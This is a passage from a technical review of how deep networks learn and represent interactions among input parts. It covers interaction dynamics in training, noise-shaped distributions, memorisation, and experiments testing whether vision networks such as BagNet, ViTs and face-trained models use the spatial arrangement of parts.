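The reference-model test examines a finished network, whereas Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, tracked the strength of interactions of each order throughout training. They studied networks for images, film reviews and 3D shapes. Before training, random weights produced mostly medium-order interactions. In the first phase of training, medium- and high-order interactions shrank almost to nothing while low-order ones grew. In the second, the networks learned interactions of higher and higher order. The second phase began at about the point where the gap between training error and error on unseen examples started to widen, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

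The researchers explain the second phase with a model of noise. They treat training as a process that gradually removes noise from the weights, and they treat the interactions of the finished network, $w^*$, as the target that training approaches. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the scores becomes noise of variance $2^k\sigma^2$ in an interaction of order $k$, because the interaction adds and subtracts $2^k$ scores. If the noise terms are independent, a network trained under that noise minimises

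$$\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\bigl(y_S - \sum_{T \subseteq S} w_T\bigr)^2\Bigr] + \sigma^2 \sum_T 2^{|T|}\, w_T^2,$$

where $y_S$ is the finished network's score with the variables in $S$ visible. The second term is a penalty that doubles with each variable added to the group.

The effect is easiest to calculate for a single interaction on its own. All $k$ members are visible in one masked input out of $2^k$, so the first term becomes $2^{-k}(w^* - w)^2$, and the minimum is at

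$$w = \frac{w^*}{1 + 4^k \sigma^2}.$$

| Order | Share of final strength, $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ | Share of final strength, $\sigma^2 = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 100% |
| 2 | 86% | 100% |
| 3 | 61% | 99% |
| 4 | 28% | 98% |
| 6 | 2% | 71% |

With a lot of noise, the network has almost all of its single-variable effects and almost none of its six-way interactions. As the noise falls, it gains the complex interactions too.

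The curves from this model match the measured strengths well, but the researchers take the final interactions from the trained network and choose the noise level at each stage of training to get the best match. The derivation explains why networks learn complex interactions late, but it doesn't show that these interactions are wrong. A network whose task required a rule with six parts would also learn that rule late.

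He and colleagues describe three phases of training instead of two. In the middle phase, the network learns more complex interactions that generalise less well, but test error keeps falling, though more and more slowly. The gap between training and test error keeps widening only in the last phase, when test error may also rise. So at least some of the complex interactions learned in the middle phase are probably useful.

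Evidence from outside the Shanghai group supports this timing. Becker and colleagues used their random-label method to measure how far a vision transformer memorised individual images during training on ImageNet. After each round, they froze the network and trained a new output layer to predict the random labels. With an untrained network, the new layer could not learn the random labels. In ordinary training, accuracy on them began to rise shortly before the training and test accuracies separated, at around round 20. Random-label accuracy also rose with depth, from almost zero after the first layer to high values in the later ones. The first layer's output contains much detail about each image, but the random labels became predictable only after later layers had turned it into more abstract features. Complex interactions and memorisation of individual images thus both appear at about the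 time overfitting starts, although none of these studies measured both in the same network.

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* extends the two phases to fine-tuning, in which developers train an already trained language model further on examples of a particular task. Within roughly the first 1,000 steps, the models lost many complex interactions whose positive and negative effects cancelled. After that, they mainly gained new ones of the same kind. In most cases, more than half of the strength of the interactions that survived also appeared in another language model, compared with almost none for those that disappeared.

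The comparison model had a different design but was not trained on held-out data, so the result is hard to interpret for newly learned interactions. If the comparison model had not gone through the same fine-tuning, it would not have learned anything specific to the new task, and even a valid legal phrase learned from legal examples would look like noise.

### Decay-shaped and spindle-shaped distributions

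The two phases suggest a way to estimate, without training a reference model, how much of a network's interaction strength is noise. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose that interactions that generalise have a decay-shaped distribution of strength, with most of it at order one and less at each higher order, while those that do not generalise have a spindle-shaped distribution, with most of it at medium orders.

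The spindle comes from counting. Ten variables form 10 groups of one, 45 of two, 120 of three, 210 of four and 252 of five, after which the numbers fall again. If every interaction is random noise of about the same size, the total strength at each order is proportional to the number of groups. In a trained network not all the variables interact, so the researchers allow for a smaller effective number of variables:

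$$A_{\text{spindle}}(m) = \beta \binom{\alpha n}{m}.$$

Here $m$ is the order, $\alpha$ shrinks the number of variables $n$, and $\beta$ sets the overall strength. With ten variables and an $\alpha$ of 0.8, the peak moves from order five to order four. The gamma function extends the formula to values of $\alpha n$ that are not whole numbers.

They model the decay-shaped part by taking the network's own interactions and weakening them with the noise model of the training phases, which shrinks high-order interactions most. Like the other part, it has two adjustable numbers, which set the amount of noise and the overall strength. To separate the two parts, they measure the positive and negative strength of the interactions at each order and choose the four numbers that make the sum of the two curves fit these measurements best.

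They tested the method by damaging trained networks, in one experiment by adding random noise to the weights and in another by altering the input pictures slightly in the direction that most disturbs the network. In both cases, the new interactions followed a spindle-shaped distribution. As the damage increased, the fitted spindle grew and the decay-shaped part hardly changed. They also kept training image networks and a BERT model until the models overfitted, and the interactions that emerged followed a spindle-shaped distribution as well.

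The damage experiments show that the spindle tracks random disturbance, but random disturbance is different from memorising training images. The overfitting experiment is more relevant, but it relies on the widening gap in error and doesn't test which interactions generalise. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues say that the method describes a general trend and cannot classify any single interaction. For example, the pair of sleeve and car door has order two, so the fit would probably assign it to the decay-shaped part, although the network memorised it from one photograph. An investigator can use the two distributions to judge how overfitted a network is, but needs the reference-model test to judge a particular coalition.

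### Training with wrong labels

In ordinary training, nobody knows which patterns a network has memorised. Li and Zhang forced memorisation by giving some training examples random labels, which a network can fit only by learning something specific to each example. They trained a five-layer network on each of several versions of the wifi data with different proportions of random labels. Dictionary coverage and the consistency of the interactions' signs both fell as the proportion rose.

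This supports the recurrence tests, because the cause of the change is known. But the two measures also fell when Li and Zhang added noise to the inputs instead, so low recurrence does not show that memorisation is the cause. A stronger experiment would use an image network and compare correctly labelled pictures with mislabelled ones. If the reference-model test is sound, the interactions behind a wrong label should fail it much more often than those behind a correct one.

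### A face as a higher-order interaction

The face in the 2021 example is a composite feature of order three or four. Such features are, on average, less likely to generalise than the effect of a single patch, and a network tends to learn them later, when it is starting to overfit. This complicates the 2021 claim, because the strong interactions among many inputs that look the most like prototype features belong to the type that generalises least.

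The evidence does not rule out the face as a pattern that generalises. The percentages by order are averages over arbitrary blocks of photographs, and about a third of the effect at order six did generalise. A face may well belong to that third, since faces are common and similar to one another. Zhang and colleagues tested their nine annotated face parts only for dictionary coverage, so they did not measure how well groups of face parts generalise.

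Order also depends on how the investigator divides the input. With the feature-block method, a face that fits inside one block has order one.

Merging variables adds up the interactions inside the merged group. If the parts in a group $G$ become one variable $g$, its separate effect is

$$I'(\{g\}) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq U \subseteq G} I(U).$$

In the invented face detector, this sum is $1 + 1 + 1 + 5 = 8$. The three-way interaction of 5 is now part of a single order-one effect, so a chart of generalisation by order would show it among the simple patterns.

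Merging parts can also make two networks look more alike than they are. If the target network responds to the eyes and mouth together and the reference model responds only to the nose, they share no interactions when the parts are separate variables. When the whole face is one variable, both have a positive effect of order one, and the face passes the test. This may partly explain why low-order interactions generalise better, since two networks are more likely to respond to the same region than to combine its parts in the same way.

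It therefore makes sense to run the reference-model test twice, once with coarse variables to check whether both networks use the face region at all, and once with separate parts to check whether the eyes, nose and mouth have a salient three-way interaction of the same sign in both. Only a shared three-way interaction supports the 2021 description of a face, and the evidence is more convincing if several reference models agree.

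### Memorised examples and memorised interactions

Feldman's memorisation score measures whether a network gets an example right only because it trained on that example. Computing it exactly would mean retraining the network without each example in turn. *Anatomy of a failure* avoids most of this work by scoring only the 5 per cent of training examples that are hardest to learn, on the assumption that networks rarely memorise the rest. According to *APEX* (2026), Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found in 2020 that high scores fall mostly on atypical or difficult examples. *APEX* adds that the score alone does not separate unusual but correctly labelled pictures, such as a rare breed of dog, which are worth memorising, from mislabelled ones, which are not.

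The score belongs to an example and an interaction belongs to a group of inputs, so neither can stand in for the other. A network may need to train on a picture to get it right and still rely on a sensible pattern there. The two ideas can be combined, however. For a group $S$ in a training picture $x$, an investigator could compute

$$\text{mem}(S, x) = \mathbb{E}[I(S) \mid \text{trained with } x] - \mathbb{E}[I(S) \mid \text{trained without } x],$$

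averaged over many training runs. Suppose the sleeve and car door have an average interaction of 2.0 in networks that trained on the photograph and 0.1 in networks that did not. The score is 1.9, and the networks have memorised the pair from that photograph. If the three face parts score 5.0 and 4.8, the difference is only 0.2, and they learned the face mostly from other pictures. Training each network on a random half of the data would keep the cost down, because one collection of networks would then serve for every picture.

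Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also found that, during overfitting, complex interactions appeared on only a few inputs, which they call confusing samples, while most inputs kept simple ones. Many confusing samples were among the examples with the highest error, but the two sets were not the same. Two image networks with the same design and training data but different starting weights had almost entirely different confusing samples. When the researchers copied the first-layer weights of one trained network into two others, then trained each on a separate set of 1,000 pictures, the two still had similar confusing samples.

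Confusing samples are therefore partly a property of one training run, whereas Feldman's score averages over many runs. A picture may fail the reference-model test because it happens to confuse the target network and not the reference model, even if the target network has memorised nothing about it. Using several reference models with independent starting weights reduces this problem.

Rare examples are harder to deal with. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, studied a linear model with many possible features, most of them rare. Each training example contains only a few features, and the model uses the smallest weights that fit the training data as closely as possible. They proved that the model can learn features that appear only once in training and predict well on new examples that combine several of them. If the training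 labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected error from combining $t$ such features is at most about $\sigma^2 t$.

They then tested networks that add three handwritten digits, using a dataset where high digits were rare and 9 was the rarest. They also inserted handwritten characters from other alphabets, each kind only once. A network that processed the three images separately and then combined the results could handle new sums with two of these characters, provided it had memorised its training data. Networks did much worse if strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, had prevented memorisation. A network that processed the three images together also did much worse.

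The reference-model test would probably reject what the successful network had learned. A character that occurs once can be in only one half of the data, so the reference model cannot learn it. A pattern that fails the test may therefore be valid but absent from the held-out data. The experiment also counts against treating joint effects as the main sign of learning. The correct answer is a sum, so the three digits do not interact in the number the network has to produce, and the network that kept them separate generalised better.

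### When a network stores whole patterns

In *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (2016), Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield describe mathematically how storing features differs from storing whole patterns. Their network scores how well an input matches each stored pattern, raises each score to a power $n$, and adds up the results. If the two best scores are 10 and 9, a power of 2 gives them similar weights, 100 and 81. With a power of 30, the better match counts about 24 times as much. At low powers, many stored patterns contribute to each answer, and after training on handwritten digits they look like strokes and fragments. At high powers, the closest pattern almost entirely determines the answer, and the stored patterns look like whole digits.

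The power also limits the order of the interactions. Suppose a stored face has three parts, each of which adds 1 to the match when it is visible. With $n = 2$, the complete face scores 9, with 1 from each part, 2 from each pair and nothing from the three-way interaction. With $n = 3$, it scores 27, with 1 from each part, 6 from each pair and 6 from the three-way interaction. A network of this kind therefore needs a power of at least three to represent a three-part face as a single interaction.

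This complicates the view that high order is a sign of overfitting. A stored pattern that resembles a typical digit produces high-order interactions and is still useful for new digits. The same mechanism could store one particular training image. Order shows how much of a pattern has to be present, but investigators need other data to tell whether the pattern is typical. Krotov and Hopfield's networks are also much simpler than VGG-16, so their account offers a possible mechanism for a face feature but isn't evidence that image classifiers use it.

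### Memory and context in language models

Work on language models also uses the word "memorisation" in another sense. *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs* splits a model's interactions into memorisation effects and in-context reasoning effects, which come from reasoning from the prompt. These effects add up to the model's confidence in its next word. Memorisation effects can be foundational or chaotic. In-context reasoning can strengthen, eliminate or reverse an inference pattern.

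The split helps show whether an answer depends on the prompt, but it does not separate recurring patterns from individual training examples. A model could associate "Paris" with "France" after reading thousands of documents, or complete an obscure sentence after reading it once, and both would count as memorisation rather than reasoning from the prompt. To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to search the training text for the words in the interaction, or compare the model with one whose training text did not contain them. Few developers publish the training text needed for this search.

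## Testing whether vision networks use the arrangement of parts

Masking some parts of a face leaves the others in place, so a strong AND interaction among the eyes, nose and mouth does not show whether the network would still detect a face if those parts were rearranged. Three hypothetical face detectors illustrate the problem.

| What the detector responds to | Three-way interaction on a normal face | Score before and after swapping the eyes and mouth |
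|---|---|---|
| Eyes, nose and mouth together, in any positions | 5 | 5, then 5 |
| Eyes, nose and mouth together, in their normal layout | 5 | 5, then 0 |
| Each part separately, with one point for each in its usual place | 0 | 3, then 1 |

Only the second detector has learned what most people would call a face. Identifying it takes both masking and rearrangement tests. Masking cannot distinguish it from the detector that accepts parts in any position, and rearranging the parts also lowers the score of the detector that scores each part separately.

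Like masking, cutting up a photograph and moving the pieces creates edges that real photographs do not have, so a network may fail because of the cuts rather than the new arrangement. The better tests control for this.

### A network that uses only local patches

An image classifier can do well without information about large-scale arrangement. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, showed this with BagNet, a ResNet-50 in which they replaced most of the filters that combine neighbouring locations. Each of the network's final features depends on a small square of the picture, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A linear classifier gives every square a score for each class, and the network averages these scores over the picture. Moving a square elsewhere would not change the average, so the network does not use any arrangement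 on a scale larger than one square.

BagNet ranked the correct class among its top five answers for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet pictures with 33-pixel squares and 80.5 per cent with 17-pixel squares. The lower figure is about the same as for AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular for images in 2012. The squares that most influenced BagNet's answers often showed things that were not part of the object. It recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the photograph.

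Brendel and Bethge tested some ordinary networks, because BagNet's success does not show that such networks work the same way. They used an algorithm that scrambles a picture's layout but keeps the statistics of its local textures. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, although people found many of the scrambled objects hard to recognise.

They also tested for interactions between distant parts. Let $M$ be a set of masked patches that are more than one square apart. For BagNet's raw class scores,

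$$v(N) - v(N \setminus M) = \sum_{i \in M} \bigl[v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})\bigr],$$

so masking the patches together costs exactly as much as the separate losses added up. For other networks, they measured the correlation between the two sides over many pictures. In VGG-16 they found few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, and more in deeper and more accurate networks.

This measure can miss interactions. If masking the patches together always caused half the sum of the losses from masking each one separately, the two quantities would correlate perfectly even though the patches were strongly redundant.

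BagNet is also useful as a control for the coalition methods. Its raw scores contain no interactions between distant blocks, but its log odds can, because they also depend on the scores of other classes. Investigators who use log odds could run the same calculation on BagNet to measure how large these spurious interactions become.

### Scrambled silhouettes

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, removed texture by testing VGG-19 on black silhouettes. The correct label was among the network's top five answers for 20 of 40 silhouettes, so it could use outlines to some extent. Its mistakes suggested that it used small pieces of outline. For example, it mistook a bear drawn with straight edges for a warplane and a stretcher, not for other animals.

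To test this, Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes that the network had classified correctly and rearranged their parts, keeping most of the local edges. The network still ranked the correct label in its top five for five of the six. Ten students identified 23 per cent of the scrambled objects after viewing each for one second, and 37 per cent with unlimited time. When the original outlines were instead given saw-toothed edges, the network failed but people had no difficulty.

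They concluded that these networks have "no access to global object shapes". Six pictures are too few to support such a strong claim, and the results weaken it. The probability of the correct label was on average 2.26 times higher for the intact silhouettes than for the scrambled ones. The arrangement of parts affected the networks, though far less than it affects people.

A network may also ignore shape because of how it was trained, even if its design could represent shape. In *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, Jarvers and Neumann (2024) trained networks on simple objects that could be classified either by shape or by colour or texture. One class might contain wide rectangles in red or blue and the other tall rectangles in green or magenta. VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two transformers all learned the colour or texture and performed at about chance on grey rectangles. When shape was the only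 clue, some designs, including simple convolutional networks, learned it almost perfectly. Jarvers and Neumann traced the preference to training, where weight updates for pictures of one colour or texture reinforce one another more than updates for pictures of one shape. When they reduced this reinforcement, the networks could learn shape too.

### Two pictures from the same sixteen pieces

A stricter test changes only the positions of the pieces. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) built pairs of pictures by arranging the same 16 square pieces in a four-by-four grid. The pieces might form a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other.

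They made the pairs with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time:

1. Start with a canvas of noise and choose a rearrangement of its 16 pieces.
2. Ask the model what noise to remove if the canvas is to become a wolf.
3. Rearrange the pieces and ask what noise to remove if the new canvas is to become an elephant.
4. Move the second answer back to the original arrangement, combine it with the first, and remove that noise.
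5. Repeat until the picture is finished.

Every pair uses the same style, black paint on a grey background, and two of nine animals. A network passes on a pair only if it names both animals correctly. For a network $f$ and $P$ pairs, the configural shape score is

$$\text{CSS}(f) = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{i=1}^{P} \mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\bigr],$$

where $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ are the two pictures of pair $i$, the $y$s are their labels, and the bracket counts 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. Guessing at random gives $1/81$, or about 1.2 per cent. A network that used only the content of the pieces would score exactly zero, because it would give both pictures the same answer.

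Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks on 72 pairs.

| Network | Top answer correct on ImageNet | Configural shape score | Pairs passed, out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel squares | 41.38% | 2.78% | 2 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel squares | 55.08% | 1.38% | 1 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | 61.28% | 5.5% | 4 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 76.35% | 23.61% | 17 |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 84.1% | 61.11% | 44 |
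| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on pictures with text | 74.96% | 77.78% | 56 |

The supervised ViT-B/16 and the SigLIP network have similar designs and almost equal accuracy on ImageNet, but SigLIP passed more than three times as many pairs. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is therefore a poor guide to whether a network uses the arrangement of parts. BagNet stayed close to chance. Its squares can cross the seams between pieces, so it should have done better if those seams were enough to identify the animal.

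The best networks came close to the human participants' score, with people viewing each picture for 750 milliseconds. The 2018 conclusion is therefore out of date for vision networks in general. It still describes many networks trained only to predict labels, though not completely. ResNet-50 scored 16.67 per cent, but the supervised ViT-B/16 passed 17 pairs that no network could pass from the content of the pieces alone.

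The comparison between the ViT-B/16 and SigLIP does not isolate the effect of training, because their answers were obtained differently. SigLIP matched each picture against text descriptions of the nine animals. The supervised ViT-B/16 chose among the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which Doshi and colleagues then grouped into the nine animals. The painted style could also have put the ViT-B/16 at a disadvantage. Doshi and colleagues argue that the style did not stop low-scoring networks from recognising the animals, because these networks could often name one of the two pictures.

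Another comparison kept supervised training but changed how the network represents position. A transformer processes patches as a set, so it needs extra information about where each one belongs. The standard ViT-B/16 has a learned code for each fixed position. Two versions instead encode the offset between patches. One scored 38.89 per cent, and the other, which uses rotary encoding, scored 51.38 per cent. A supervised network's score depends strongly on how it encodes position. Position encoding cannot explain the gap to SigLIP, because SigLIP's ViT-B/16 also has a learned code for each fixed position.

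An older measure of shape use ranks networks differently. Researchers give a network a picture with the outline of one object and the texture of another, and record which of the two objects it names. Training on pictures with altered textures made networks favour the outline much more often but hardly changed their configural shape scores. A network can favour outlines over textures and still rely on small pieces of outline, as VGG-19 seemed to do with the bear.

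The test is limited because the diffusion model determines which arrangements are possible, and the pieces are arbitrary squares instead of parts such as eyes and legs. Doshi and colleagues note that it does not directly test how a network composes parts. SigLIP's score of 77.78 per cent does not show that it has a unit for "eyes above nose above mouth". But the ranking is stable, since scores on a set of 1,440 pairs correlated at 0.99 with the original scores.

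### Where the arrangement enters the computation

In a transformer, patches exchange information only through attention, in which each patch takes in a weighted mixture of the other patches' features. To find which layers of DINOv2-B/14 combine distant parts, Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in the trained network one layer at a time. In one condition, each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps of it on the grid, and in the other, only to patches farther away. The class token, which collects the information for the final answer, could still attend to all patches.

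Restricting attention to nearby patches in the middle layers sharply lowered the configural shape score and changed the class token, while restricting it to distant patches had little or no effect. Both restrictions had less effect in the early and late layers. The supervised ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches, as its low score suggests.

A patch in this network is 14 pixels wide, so a two-step neighbourhood spans about 70 pixels, roughly the size of one of the 16 pieces. "Long-range" attention here means any attention beyond that neighbourhood, which may include the next piece as well as the far side of the animal. The experiment shows that the network combines information across pieces, but it doesn't show that the network uses the whole outline at once.

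In *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) tracked position and content separately through the layers. In high-scoring networks, information about each patch's position stayed intact into the deeper layers, while attention changed each patch's content according to its surroundings. When they removed the influence of the surroundings in the middle layers, the score collapsed.

### Tests borrowed from face perception

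Psychologists have long argued that people perceive a face as a whole. They rely on three main effects:

- *Inversion.* Turning a face upside down makes it harder to recognise, by more than the same change does for most objects.
- *Composite faces.* Two identical top halves look different when joined to different bottom halves. The illusion disappears when the experimenter slides the halves out of line.
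- *Part and whole.* People recognise a nose better in a face than by itself.

The composite test is particularly relevant to coalitions because it checks for joint effects and arrangement together. The bottom half changes how the top half is perceived, but only when the two halves are in their normal positions.

In *Distinct Computational Mechanisms Underlie Holistic Processing of Faces and Non-Face Line Patterns*, Akbari and Dobs (2025) ran the composite test on three VGG-16 networks. One was trained to recognise 423 object categories, one was trained to identify 1,714 people, and one was untrained. At each layer, they compared the features of two composites and measured how much the similarity changed when they misaligned the halves. Faces produced the effect only in the network trained to identify people. The effect was strongest in the later layers, and turning the faces upside down disrupted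 it. Abstract line patterns produced an effect in both trained networks, whether upright or upside down. The untrained network showed no effect.

In *Holistic Face Processing Emerges Through Contextual Part Enrichment in Face-Trained Vision Transformers*, Saha, Konkle and Alvarez (2026) found the inversion effect in all four of their face-trained networks and none of the other three. They then changed only the nose in a picture. In face-trained transformers, the new nose altered the features of the patches around it, and these changes alone shifted the identity the network represented. The shift was much smaller for upside-down faces, and object-trained transformers did not show it.

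Of all the experiments on networks, this one comes closest to the idea of eyes, nose and mouth working as a unit. But its networks had learned to tell one person from another, whereas the network in the 2021 example detects people, which makes it more like the object-trained networks. A network can tell a person from a car by the presence of an eye, but it needs finer information to tell two people apart.

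Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) seem to contradict this in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*. They took five networks trained on objects and retrained only the last layer to separate faces from objects. Accuracy was 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points lower for upside-down faces than for upright ones, with no comparable loss for objects. The effect persisted in networks trained without pictures of animals.

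The two results may not conflict, because Zhao and colleagues measured whether the network called a picture a face, while Saha and colleagues measured how far a picture was from a person's average face. Zhao and colleagues' comparison with objects is also weak, because the network had only two possible answers. An upside-down chair is still a non-face, so turning it over should not make it harder to classify. The drop for upside-down faces shows that the features depend on orientation, which is some evidence that they are sensitive to layout, but not that the parts act as a unit.

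In *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026) varied how many upright faces a network trained on and found that the inversion effect grew with their number.

Experiments with invented objects suggest that holistic processing depends more on the task than on whether the objects are faces. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Face-like holistic Processing in Non-Face Stimuli*, placed symbols inside a pentagon. In one version, the group an object belonged to depended on two distances between symbols. Long with wide and short with narrow belonged to group 1, and the two mixed combinations belonged to group 2, so neither distance alone predicted the group. In a control version, the group depended on which symbols were present, regardless of their position.

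The researchers trained 20 copies of ResNet-18 on each version. The copies that had to use distances showed all four effects tested: inversion, misalignment, composite and part–whole. In the control copies, the inversion and misalignment effects were much weaker and the other two reversed. People showed a broadly similar pattern. A network thus treats parts as a whole when its task requires it, so there is little reason to expect a network to treat a face as a whole if it can solve its task with separate parts.

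It is harder to say what face-trained networks have learned about layout. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* reports that two such networks with different designs responded to changes in a face's features and in the spacing between them. But altering the spacing in a photograph also alters the shading and texture between the features. Lee, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception*, removed these cues by using textureless faces that differed only in geometry. Networks tuned on face photographs did very poorly on these faces, while networks tuned on the textureless faces transferred readily to textured ones. Sensitivity to spacing in photographs is therefore weak evidence that a network represents the geometry of a face.

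Psychologists also disagree about what the effects show in people. Cheng and Little (2025), in *Second-order facial features are processed analytically in composite faces*, found that participants' responses to upright faces best fitted a mixture of processing the two halves in parallel and attending to one. If so, even a strong composite effect does not necessarily mean that the halves have merged into one representation.

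### Units that combine part detectors

The tests described so far compare inputs with outputs or with the features of whole layers. Other researchers look for a composite pattern in a single unit (the smallest component that produces a number) or in a filter, which applies the same calculation at every position.

The best-known example is a car detector in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues traced the connections into this unit and found that it combined units for windows, car bodies and wheels from the layer below. Windows excited the car unit in the upper part of its receptive field and inhibited it in the lower part, while wheels did the reverse. Olah and colleagues call such a connected group a circuit. Here the arrangement can be read directly from the weights, which masking does not allow.

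A circuit like this may not produce a positive three-way interaction. Suppose the windows, body and wheels each send a signal of 1 when they are in place, and the car unit adds the signals, subtracts a threshold and outputs zero if the result is negative.

| Threshold | Output for one part | Output for two parts | Output for three parts | Interaction of each pair | Three-way interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
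| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | +1 | −1 |

With a threshold of 2, the unit is a pure AND of all three parts. With a threshold of 1, it responds to any two parts and most strongly to a complete car, but the three-way interaction is negative. We therefore learn different things from reading a circuit and from computing interactions, even for the same unit.

In *Do Semantic Parts Emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Abel Gonzalez-Garcia, Davide Modolo and Vittorio Ferrari compared the locations of filter responses with hand-drawn boxes around parts such as wheels and heads. Filters matched only a minority of the annotated parts, and a combination of filters usually matched a part better than any single filter. Zhao and colleagues found that the responses of 10 to 20 per cent of the units feeding their networks' final layer correlated with correct answers about faces. This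 correlation does not show that the networks would fail on faces without those units.

An older model shows that a single unit can be enough to detect how parts are arranged. *Neural tuning size is a key factor underlying holistic face processing* (Tan and Poggio, 2014) uses a simplified model of the visual cortex in which each unit stores a template cut from a training face and responds according to how well a new picture matches it. Large templates covered several parts of a face but less than half of it, and small ones covered about one part.

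Each unit with a large template produced the composite effect by itself, but a thousand units with small templates did not produce it even when combined, although they covered the whole face. Tan and Poggio conclude that holistic processing comes in degrees and may simply be a by-product of large templates. In *A specialized face-processing network*, Farzmahdi, Rajaei and colleagues (2016) built a related model with separate layers for parts, views and identities. The composite and inversion effects appeared in the identity layer but not in the layer of part templates. These models store their templates directly from faces, so they show one way a face feature could work, not how trained classifiers recognise people.

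### Following interactions from layer to layer

The Shanghai group's alternative is to compute interactions at every layer without identifying units. For each group of inputs, Cheng and colleagues compare the effect at a layer with the effect at the final layer. If both have the same sign, the shared part is the smaller of the two, and if the signs differ, nothing is shared. Any strength at the layer beyond the shared part is forgotten later, and any strength at the final layer beyond it is new. They add up these amounts for each order and compute two ratios:

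$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{shared strength}}{\text{final strength}}, \qquad \text{redundancy} = \frac{\text{forgotten strength}}{\text{strength at this layer}}.$$

Suppose a middle layer has an interaction of 3 among the eyes, nose and mouth and one of 2 among the eyes, mouth and hair. The final layer has 5 for the first group and 0 for the second. The completeness for order three is $3/5$, and the redundancy is $2/5$.

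Most of the final interactions appeared early, but complex ones were still not highly complete in late layers, and the most complex ones emerged late and were unstable. The two ratios are more informative than the metric $T$, which rose through BERT's layers, because they separate interactions that later layers keep from those they remove. If a face were a high-order interaction, it would probably become complete only near the output. That fits the late composite effect in the face-trained VGG-16, though nobody has measured both interaction completeness and the composite effect in one network.

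All the scores here also come from masking, so the method cannot show at which layer the arrangement starts to matter. Doshi and colleagues instead used whole pictures, measuring how similar a network's features were for two pictures built from the same pieces but showing different animals, and for two pictures of the same animal built from different pieces. In EVA-CLIP, one of the highest scorers, the pictures with the same pieces had more similar features in the early layers, but after about the middle layers the pictures of the same animal did. In ResNet-50, the pictures with the same pieces had more similar features up to the last layer.

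Tang, Chin and colleagues (2022), in *The contribution of object identity and configuration to scene representation*, found an apparently opposite order in four convolutional networks that processed scenes. Early layers were more sensitive to the arrangement of objects, and later layers to which objects were present. This is probably because an early layer computes separate values for each location, so moving an object changes many of them. This sensitivity does not show that the network uses the arrangement to produce its answer.

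### One unit or the whole network?

Researchers disagree about where in a network a composite pattern is located. Those who study circuits describe it as a unit or a small group of connected units whose weights an investigator can read. Cheng and colleagues object that work linking units to named concepts has no mathematically guaranteed boundary for each concept. An investigator has to decide how strongly a unit must respond to wheels to count as a wheel detector. Measuring interactions avoids that decision, but the investigator still has to choose how strong an interaction must be to count as salient.

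Two results count against relying on single units. In *Network Dissection* (2017), David Bau and colleagues labelled units by how well their responses overlapped with annotated objects, parts and textures. When they mixed the units of a layer by a random rotation, far fewer of the mixed units matched a concept, although the layer as a whole held the same information and was just as useful for classification. Olah and colleagues themselves found that, in the next layer, the network spread the car unit's signal over several units that responded mainly to dogs.

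The input–output description has the opposite weakness. Suppose one network has a unit that outputs 5 when the eyes, nose and mouth are all visible, and another has two units that each output 2.5 under the same condition. Both networks give the same score for every masked picture, so they have the same interactions. An investigator cannot tell from these scores which network they have, or whether either would accept a rearranged face.

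The experiments on transformers suggest an answer between these positions. In the networks that Saha and colleagues studied, changing the nose changed the features of neighbouring patches. A face pattern of this kind would consist of the way the parts change one another's features through attention, and no single unit would represent it.

To test these possibilities in a particular network, an investigator can compute the interaction of the eyes, nose and mouth on normal faces and on faces with the parts rearranged, then disable one unit, or one group of attention connections, and compute both again. If disabling a single unit removed the interaction on normal faces but left the separate effects of the parts intact, the pattern would depend on that unit. If disabling any of many units reduced the interaction a little, the pattern would be spread across those units. If the interaction was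 equally strong on rearranged faces, that would show that the network needs the parts but not their layout.
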